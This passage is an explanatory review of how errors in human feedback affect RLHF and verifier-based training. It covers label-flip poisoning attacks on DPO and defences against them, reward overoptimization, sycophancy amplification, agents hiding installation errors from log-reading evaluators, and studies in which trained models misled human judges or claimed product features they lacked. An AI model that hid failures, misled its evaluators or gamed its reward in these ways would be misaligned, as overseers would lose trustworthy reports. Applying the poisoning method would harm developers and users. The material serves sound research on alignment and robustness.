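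Experiments show the same failure. Many use direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of RLHF that fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, used a simple statistical rule to choose which comparisons to flip, based on features of the answers such as their length. They then trained a small language model and tested how often it told the preferred answer from the rejected one on clean data. With 40% of the labels flipped in one data set, accuracy fell from 99% to 59% under ordinary DPO. Two variants that assume a fixed flip rate reached 61% and 57%.

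The method that Xu and colleagues propose estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison, and it kept accuracy at 99%. In effect, it learns which kinds of comparison the annotators get wrong and reverses labels that are more likely wrong than right. However, it has to be given the relevant features. In this test, the estimator used only answer lengths, but the flips came from the same family of rules that it was designed to fit. The proof that its estimates converge quickly also assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences accurately. If something outside the chosen features sways an annotator, the estimates could still be wrong.

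### When the model of the human is slightly wrong

People also depart from the Boltzmann model in ways unrelated to flipped labels. For example, they overvalue immediate rewards and overestimate their control over chance events. Chan and colleagues simulated people with such biases and had a learner infer their rewards from their behaviour. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy sometimes did worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that knew the type of bias, even without knowing its exact strength, did better than one that assumed noise.

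No model of a person will be exact, so it matters how close the model has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that watches a person act and picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model of the person. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. They also assume that the correct model would recover the true reward from the same data.

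Theorem 2 in their paper is a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data set, any assumed model of the human and any error ε, however small, there is a possible human who differs from the model by less than ε in every situation but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest that the range of candidate rewards allows, even though the recorded actions are the ones this human is most likely to take.

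In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. An unknown parameter, also between 0 and 1, determines whether the person values low or high numbers. The only recorded choice is 1, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice infers a parameter near 1. But suppose that people with a parameter below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 1. The recorded choice is then strong evidence for a parameter near 0, even though the interval can be so narrow that this quirk hardly affects the person's behaviour overall.

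Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice. The quirk has to occur at exactly the recorded actions, and the data may be untypical of the person, who would rarely take actions close to the recorded ones. They rule it out by assuming strong log-concavity, which means that for each action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as the parameter rises can't become more attractive again as it rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

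Under this assumption, Theorem 3 bounds the average squared error of the inferred reward by

2D/c,

where D is the divergence between the person and the model, averaged over the situations that the person actually encounters. The reasoning is short if data are plentiful. The learner picks the best-fitting reward, which can improve on the fit of the true reward by at most D, because a perfect fit has a divergence of zero. With curvature c, a reward at distance x from the best-fitting one fits worse by at least cx²/2. So cx²/2 is at most D, and x² is at most 2D/c. The bound is linear in the squared error, so cutting D to a hundredth cuts the possible distance to a tenth.

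The experiments agree with the theorem. In small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the learner inferred the landing pad's position from players who misjudged the engines or were still learning. Small divergences led to small reward errors throughout. The researchers also recorded ten real players and trained a policy to imitate them. These players tended to neglect gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the reward steadily improved as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this human policy.

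All of these biases existed before anyone recorded the data, and nobody chose them to mislead the learner, so they are systematic rather than strategic errors. The reasons for hope are much weaker against someone who can read and alter the data set, since that person can place a bias exactly on the recorded examples or supply atypical ones. Hong and colleagues warn that if log-concavity fails, someone who trusts the bound could unknowingly infer a catastrophically wrong reward. They found that log-concavity can fail without an adversary, in a simple grid where moving up is best at low and high values of the parameter but not in between.

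Even when log-concavity holds, the bound also gives less protection than it seems to, as the confident answers show. The same reasoning applies to the comparisons as a whole, with c measuring how precisely they determine each feature's value. Suppose that the tone differs in only 200 of the 10,000 comparisons instead of 2,000, and that annotators flip 100 votes instead of 1,000. The flip rate drops from 10% to 1%, and the divergence D from 0.14 to 0.014. The reward model still gives the confident tone a value of 2.49, because the proportions within the group are the same. The theorem remains true, but c has also fallen about tenfold because fewer comparisons test the value of tone. Someone can therefore mislead the learner by flipping only a few votes if they choose a feature that differs in few comparisons.

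### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who wants a particular policy has to find the flips that produce it. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) shows how to do this for DPO with log-linear policies, a simple class that scores each answer from a fixed list of features. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy alters the loss fastest. For these policies, flipping one comparison shifts the gradient by a vector proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. This shift doesn't depend on the current policy, so an attacker can compute it for every comparison before training starts.

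The attacker then needs a set of comparisons whose shifts add up to the total that makes training settle on the desired policy. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, and for some policies no such set exists. Yang and colleagues give two algorithms that succeed under certain conditions on the data. They also prove that the attacker must flip at least G/(2β) labels, where G is the length of the clean gradient at the desired policy and β is now a setting of DPO that controls how strongly each comparison counts. With G = 100 and β = 0.1, the minimum is 500 flips. Policies that conflict more sharply with the clean data usually have a larger G and so take more flips to reach.

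*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the same property for defence. A flip reverses the difference between the two answers without changing its length, so the defender can rank all comparisons by the harm a flip would do without knowing which ones the attacker flipped. One version of the defence deletes the K highest-ranked comparisons, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Another version keeps them but gives them little weight. Any flips that remain after deletion are on comparisons with less influence, which limits their total effect.

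The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons from the Reddit-based Stanford Human Preferences set and flipped 30% of the labels. They describe this rate as a stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. They measured how far the resulting policy diverged from one trained on clean data. When the flips hit the most influential comparisons, deletion reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, the divergence was 0.118 with the best version and 0.130 with a standard penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Most of the benefit thus disappears when the attacker doesn't pick the comparisons that the defender expects.

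The proofs assume a log-linear policy, training that stays within a bounded region, and a correct value of K. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies. If it is too high, the defender discards more good data than necessary, and when there are few flips the defence can do more harm than the attack. Modern language models are not log-linear, and the paper reports only preliminary experiments with small nonlinear policies.

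*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) considers a learner that collects comparisons while it acts. After each comparison, an adversary sees the honest label and may flip it, up to C times in total. The learner gives less weight to comparisons it is still very uncertain about, where a false label would do the most damage. In the paper's bound, the total loss from corruption grows in proportion to C. If the adversary can flip a fixed share of all labels, C grows with the number of labels, so the bound on the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero as training continues, similar to the error floors in learning from corrupted data.

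The learner can also focus on the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The bound on the loss from corruption is then 20 times as large as for average outcomes, while the ordinary statistical loss is only about 4.5 times as large. Corruption matters more here because an adversary can concentrate all the flips on those few outcomes.

### Inconsistent annotators who lean one way

Annotators can distort the data even when no one intends it. The Boltzmann model gives an unreliable annotator a low β, which moves their choice probabilities closer to even, whichever option is better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a different pattern in PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. They counted how often an annotator gave clearly different scores to similar requests. One annotator, for instance, gave 100 to a request for help overriding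 a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. If inconsistency were only noise, the two averages would be about the same. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A simple average therefore makes requests look less harmful than the more consistent annotators judge them to be, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not change that.

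This doesn't prove that the inconsistent annotators are wrong. Part of the difference could come from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or downweighting these annotators would improve reward models. They considered inattention as an explanation, but inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Traits such as demographics and ideology explained little of the variation, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance. A noise model with symmetric errors would miss an annotator's individual bias, though more elaborate models could include a separate bias for each annotator.

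### Labellers who misreport

Some labellers have their own reasons to influence a policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k labellers who have different rewards and may each answer as if they had another. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value across labellers. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. This approach comes from mechanism design, a branch of economics, and is meant to remove the motive for strategic errors instead of limiting their number.

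An example based on their proof shows why ordinary RLHF is not strategyproof. Ann cares only about humour and Ben only about accuracy. Policy 1 provides 0.5 units of each, while policy 2 provides 0.75 units of humour and no accuracy. If both are honest, policy 1 has a total value of 1 and policy 2 has 0.75, so the developer picks policy 1. If Ann instead pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes humour, her reported value for policy 1 drops to zero, its total drops to 0.5, and the developer picks policy 2. Ann's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to zero.

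Ann's labels can follow the Boltzmann formula exactly but with a false reward. A check for unusual noise would then find nothing, and collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of the false reward more precise. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single such labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about.

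Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a strategyproof method, one that prevents all such manipulation, achieves in the worst case at most 1/k of the best possible average value with k labellers, even with unlimited data. With ten labellers, that is a tenth. They derive this from the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, by which a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one labeller may leave the other nine with nothing they want, and the two fixed options may both be nearly worthless to everyone.

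The proposed compromise is to estimate each labeller's reward separately and take the median for every feature. Suppose three labellers value brevity at 1, 2 and 6. If the third claims 60 instead, the average jumps from 3 to 21, but the median stays at 2. To account for uncertainty, the method also judges each policy by the worst reward consistent with the data. A labeller can still gain a little by misreporting because the estimates are imperfect, but the possible gain halves when every labeller judges four times as many comparisons.

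This guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the policy independently. Ann and Ben's case breaks that assumption, because more humour means less accuracy. The data must also cover every policy that a misreport could produce, whereas ordinary RLHF guarantees only need data relevant to the best policy. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound on estimation error. The median can also differ from the average that the developer wanted to maximise. In the brevity example, the median is 2 and the average is 3, because the median doesn't reflect how strongly the third labeller feels.

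*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes two fully strategyproof alternatives. In one, the labellers vote separately on each decision the deployed system will face, and only the direction of each vote counts, so exaggeration is pointless. In the other, the developer picks one labeller at random and follows that person's preferences. Both methods choose the best policy when everybody agrees. But a vote lets 51 people with a slight preference overrule 49 with a strong one, and a randomly picked labeller may have preferences that most others oppose. The analysis also assumes the developer has already turned each person's answers into an estimate of their preferences.

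Payments are another option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to schemes that can make honesty profitable even when nobody knows the right answer, such as paying people for agreeing with others. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) aims for a scheme in which honest workers gain more influence or money over time than dishonest ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. The payment would also have to outweigh whatever the labeller gains from changing the policy.

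## Training a policy against a fallible human judge

A labeller's mistakes, whether careless or deliberate, are in the data set before training begins. But a policy trained against a judge's scores determines which outputs the judge sees next, so errors that cancel out over ordinary outputs can accumulate in the outputs that training favours.

### Keeping the best of many outputs

The simplest way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n selection. A model writes n outputs for one request, a person or a reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the output with the highest score. Suppose an output's true value V and the scoring error X are independent standard normal variables. The score is V + X, and the error averages zero over all outputs.

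For the winning output, the error no longer averages zero. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. Scores vary √2 times as widely as V alone, because the variances of V and X add up, so the top score averages about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for splitting such a score. If V and X are normal with mean zero, an output with score u has an expected true value of

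u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The two variances are equal here, so the winner has a true value of about 2.3 and an error of about 2.3.

| Outputs compared | Average top score | True value of the winner | True value with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A developer who trusts the score expects twice the output's true value. Even so, searching through more outputs keeps increasing the true value of the one selected. A noisier judge slows this improvement but doesn't reverse it. If the error varies three times as widely as the true value, the best of 1,000 outputs scores about 10 and has a true value of about 1.

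Scoring each output several times helps if the judge's errors are independent. Averaging four such scores raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to 2.9. But if the judge misreads an output the same way every time, all four scores contain the same error and the true value stays at 2.3.

### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but more likely under a heavy-tailed one, where the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

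Suppose the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped like the normal, but the chance of exceeding a large x shrinks only as 1/x³. The best of 1,000 outputs then typically scores about 12, and an output with that score has an expected true value of only 0.3. With 40,000 outputs, the top score is about 40 and the expected true value about 0.1. Outputs with a very high true value are so rare that a high score almost always comes from a very large error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value and the error are independent and the error has a much heavier tail, the expected true value of outputs above a score threshold eventually falls back to the average of all outputs as the threshold rises.

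Developers usually limit optimization by penalising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. This precaution can also fail when scores are heavy-tailed. If the starting policy's scores follow the same t distribution, a new policy that scores above 1,000 on 1% of requests, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10 at a divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead scores above 100,000 on one request in 10,000 also gains at least 10, but at a divergence of only 0.0024. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for heavy-tailed scores, any desired gain can be achieved by some policy within any divergence limit, however small. If the scores were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0024 could raise the average by at most 0.07 standard deviations.

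*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. A fixed budget then limits the average score if the tails are sub-Weibull, which roughly means that they shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition allows some heavy tails but not the 1/x³ tail above. Even when it holds, the limit on the score does not ensure that the true value rises.

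Capping the score also prevents runaway rewards, but it can introduce new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades shares. If its reward is capped in both directions, the system has no reason to avoid a huge loss more than a large one.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a Llama model, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one on 1% of requests would have a divergence of over 13 and gain only a few hundredths of a point. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the study covered only two fairly small reward models and could search only a tiny part of the possible texts.

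### Errors that depend on the output

Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the judge scores every output correctly unless its true value lies between −1 and 1, where the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The judge is therefore unbiased at every level of quality and always right about excellent outputs. But only about one output in a billion has a true value above 6, while more than one in 1,000 is a mediocre output that scores above 6 by mistake. Almost none of the highest-scoring outputs have a true value above 1.

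Systematic errors can also make a particular behaviour more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study agreement with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than this one. They prove that best-of-N selection changes the rate of agreement by exactly

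N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where the covariance is over the starting policy's answers. Agreement therefore becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the answers with the highest scores.

For example, suppose that 55% of the answers in the top tenth by score agree with the false belief and 5% of the rest do, so that 10% of all answers agree. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 answers raises the rate of agreement to 38%, and choosing the highest-scoring of 50 raises it to 55%. If the scores were unrelated to agreement, the covariance would be zero and the rate would stay at 10% however many answers the developer compared.

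Shapira and colleagues find the same pattern when a policy trains against a reward with a KL penalty. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrective ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of this change. The effect is small if the starting policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there is then little variety to select from. In the experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the policy's behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement from increasing. This works only for a behaviour the developer has already identified and can measure.

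In the best-of-1,000 example, the winner had a true value of 2.3 because the model could not control the judge's error. A trained policy may learn to produce the error reliably. Suppose a policy divides ten units of effort between accuracy and persuasion. Each unit put into accuracy adds one point to both the true value and the score, while each unit put into persuasion adds two points to the score only. A policy that starts with eight units in accuracy has a true value of 8 and a score of 12. It gets the highest possible score, 20, by putting all ten units into persuasion, so training reduces the true value to zero. If persuasion also did harm, the true value would become negative while the score kept rising.

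### Over-optimizing a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model before the policy gets worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the outputs with the gold model.

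The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues arrived at this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 outputs per request, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

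Independent normal errors cannot explain the decline, because they reduce the gain without reversing it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the results. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training earlier, and did not produce a better policy at any given divergence.

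This experiment used the gold model's verdict as the truth, so the results do not reflect human labeling errors. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model.

Later studies found the same problem in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods well when the gold score is replaced with the policy's win rate as judged by GPT-4.

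Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Optimization beyond about K = ln M brings no further benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Data helps only slowly, too: going from 1,000 to a million comparisons doubles ln M and so raises the ceiling by about 41%.

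The best gain follows the same pattern when the labels contain random mistakes. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then drew new labels from the Boltzmann model of choice, which changed 33.6% of them. The best gain still grew with the square root of ln M, though the fit was slightly less tight. In their proof for noisy labels, they rank each response by the share of its comparisons it wins. Random mistakes average out of that share, but a systematic preference for a confident tone would not.

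The judge with the best test results does not always train the best policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compares judges that reason before choosing the better of two stories with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings. One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run.

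A judge's accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show how accurately it will judge the new stories a policy learns to write. The two kinds of judge in the experiment also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the difference in results. The gold model is also an imperfect reference, since it matched the Reddit vote ordering on only 79% of held-out pairs. A limited follow-up with another AI judge was inconclusive overall.

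### A judge who sees only part of what happened

Some errors come from missing information rather than poor judgment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses evaluators who see only part of what a policy does, such as a log file, while the policy sees everything. These evaluators use the available information sensibly and have no bias towards any style.

The analysis adds one step to the usual Boltzmann model. After seeing an observation o, the evaluator considers every sequence of events s that could have produced it and gives each a probability B(s | o). The observation is then worth the average return of those sequences:

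G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the true return. When comparing two observations, the evaluator chooses the one with the higher G_obs more often, according to the Boltzmann formula. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything. If each sequence always produces the same observation, RLHF therefore learns G_obs in place of G, apart from a constant, and training then favours the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

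A sequence has an overestimation error if it looks better than it is, and an underestimation error if it looks worse. Averaged over everything a policy does,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

The paper defines two kinds of undesirable behaviour relative to a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation means that a policy has a higher apparent value and a higher average overestimation error.
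- Overjustification means that a policy has a lower true value and a lower average underestimation error. It sacrifices something of real worth to make a better impression.

Theorem 4.5 proves that a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value despite a lower true value, so by the equation above it must have either more overestimation, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which meets the definition of overjustification.

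The theorem doesn't require the policy to have any intention to deceive. The evaluator's wrong estimates are systematic errors, and training selects them.

### The hidden installation error

The paper illustrates this with an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The evaluator sees only the log, and the agent can add a command that hides error messages from it. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

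If the drivers appear in the log but CUDA does not, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failed CUDA installation. The first possibility is worth 1 point and the second −5. An evaluator who considers them equally likely values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a log with a visible failure. If CUDA installs half the time, the three policies compare as follows.

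| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

If the evaluator thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. That policy's apparent value is 4.5 and its true value is 3, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. In general, RLHF favors hiding errors if the evaluator's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty for a hidden failure. With r = 1, the evaluator must be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure before RLHF selects honest logging.

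More suspicion can also cause harm. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. Stopping after the drivers is then the best choice, with a true value of 1, while trying CUDA and logging any error has a value of −2.5. But at 90% suspicion, the evaluator values stopping at −4.4 because they suspect a hidden failure. RLHF therefore trains the agent to try CUDA and log any error, even though the installation usually fails. This is overjustification, since the agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to avoid looking suspicious.

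An evaluator who assigns a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure may be right, on average, about the policy that produced the original comparisons. After training, the agent always tries to install CUDA, so every silent log hides a failure and the evaluator's unchanged estimate is too low. The paper notes that an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy would estimate its value correctly, but knowing the exact policy is unrealistic while it is still learning.

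### When developers know what the evaluator believes

Developers could try to correct for the missing information by building the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model. If they know these beliefs exactly, the evaluator's choices reveal the average return the evaluator expects from each observation. Theorem 5.2 shows that these choices determine the true returns up to a constant and an "ambiguity", the set of changes to the returns that leave all those averages the same.

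In some tasks, the ambiguity is zero. The paper gives the example of an agent that installs NumPy, a mathematics package for Python, and can produce either a short log or a long one that the user would rather not see. Standard RLHF can lead the agent to write long logs to prove that it did the work. But if developers know how the evaluator interprets a short log, they can recover the true returns and avoid this.

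In the CUDA example, some ambiguity remains because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely. The comparisons then fit the true returns, where each kind of success is worth 11, but they fit equally well if success is worth 21 when the agent would have hidden an error and 1 when it would not. Training on the second set of values still leads the agent to hide errors, even though the model of the evaluator is exactly right.

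Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four small simulations where standard RLHF failed. The paper attributes one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that the comparisons were ambiguous there, as they were in the fourth simulation.

In practice, developers know an evaluator's beliefs only approximately. Theorem 5.4 shows that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns if there is no ambiguity. But people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system, and different evaluators may interpret the same log differently. The paper suggests letting evaluators question the policy about what they couldn't see, or combining many cheap judgments with a few expensive ones based on complete information.

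### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. The study appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. It used two tasks with known correct answers:

- QuALITY consists of questions about long passages, averaging about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words). The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage.
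- APPS consists of programming problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. They earned more for correct judgments. For QuALITY, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models, one based on evaluations of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. For APPS, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

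RLHF raised evaluators' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The researchers also calculated how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
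| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

After training, the model supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did no better than chance on this one.

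### The dispute over the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute that this was a realistic test of RLHF. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, came out in December 2025 on the ICLR 2026 blog track. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the trained model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

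Chandna and colleagues found two major problems in the code for QuALITY. First, the reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Second, the policy saw stories cut to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of these shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The policy could therefore do little to become more accurate, and its main way to earn more reward was to become more persuasive. In APPS, the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read.

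They then reran one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that reward rose while accuracy fell. In Wen and colleagues' original setup, accuracy had ended at about 50%.

A further run again omitted or shortened the stories but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. So the large gain in accuracy depended on access to the story, but missing text alone doesn't explain the original decline. The new base model or one of the smaller changes must also have played a part.

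Chandna and colleagues had too little computing power to rerun the other two settings, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the limit on the reward model's information was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper doesn't mention the restriction.

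The critique does not dispute that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. It also accepts that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But it undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces an effect this large when models are adequately informed. For APPS, the evidence is weaker than it first appeared, but nobody has shown that the effect disappears once the shortened text is restored.

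### Claims that stop following the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from a different setting in *Machine Bullshit*. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth. In a simulated shop, an AI assistant helped customers who wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. The researchers compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

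| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After RLHF, its claims followed those estimates much less closely, so it hadn't simply become confused about the products. Statements that were literally true but misleading also harmed customers' decisions more than before. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

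The size of these increases may not carry over to other systems. The models trained with RLHF were small, and their training rewarded short-term satisfaction, which favors optimistic sales claims. On two broader sets of questions, one about many kinds of advice and one about politics, misleading forms of language became only about 4 to 10 percentage points more common. Another AI model classified the statements. People often disagreed about what counted as misleading, although the AI's classification matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases.

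## Reinforcement learning with imperfect verifiers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a language model on accept-or-reject verdicts from a verifier. The verifier can be a program, which judges some kinds of work faster and more consistently than people can. For a maths problem, it compares the model's final answer with an answer key, and for a programming task it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Where no such program exists, developers often use another language model as the verifier.

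Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies and find that rule-based verifiers, which match answers against a key, err mostly by rejecting correct answers in unexpected formats, while model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based verifier had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a model judge had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

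### How random errors scale the learning signal

Most RLVR studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one 0. Each answer's learning signal, called its advantage, is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below its group's average.

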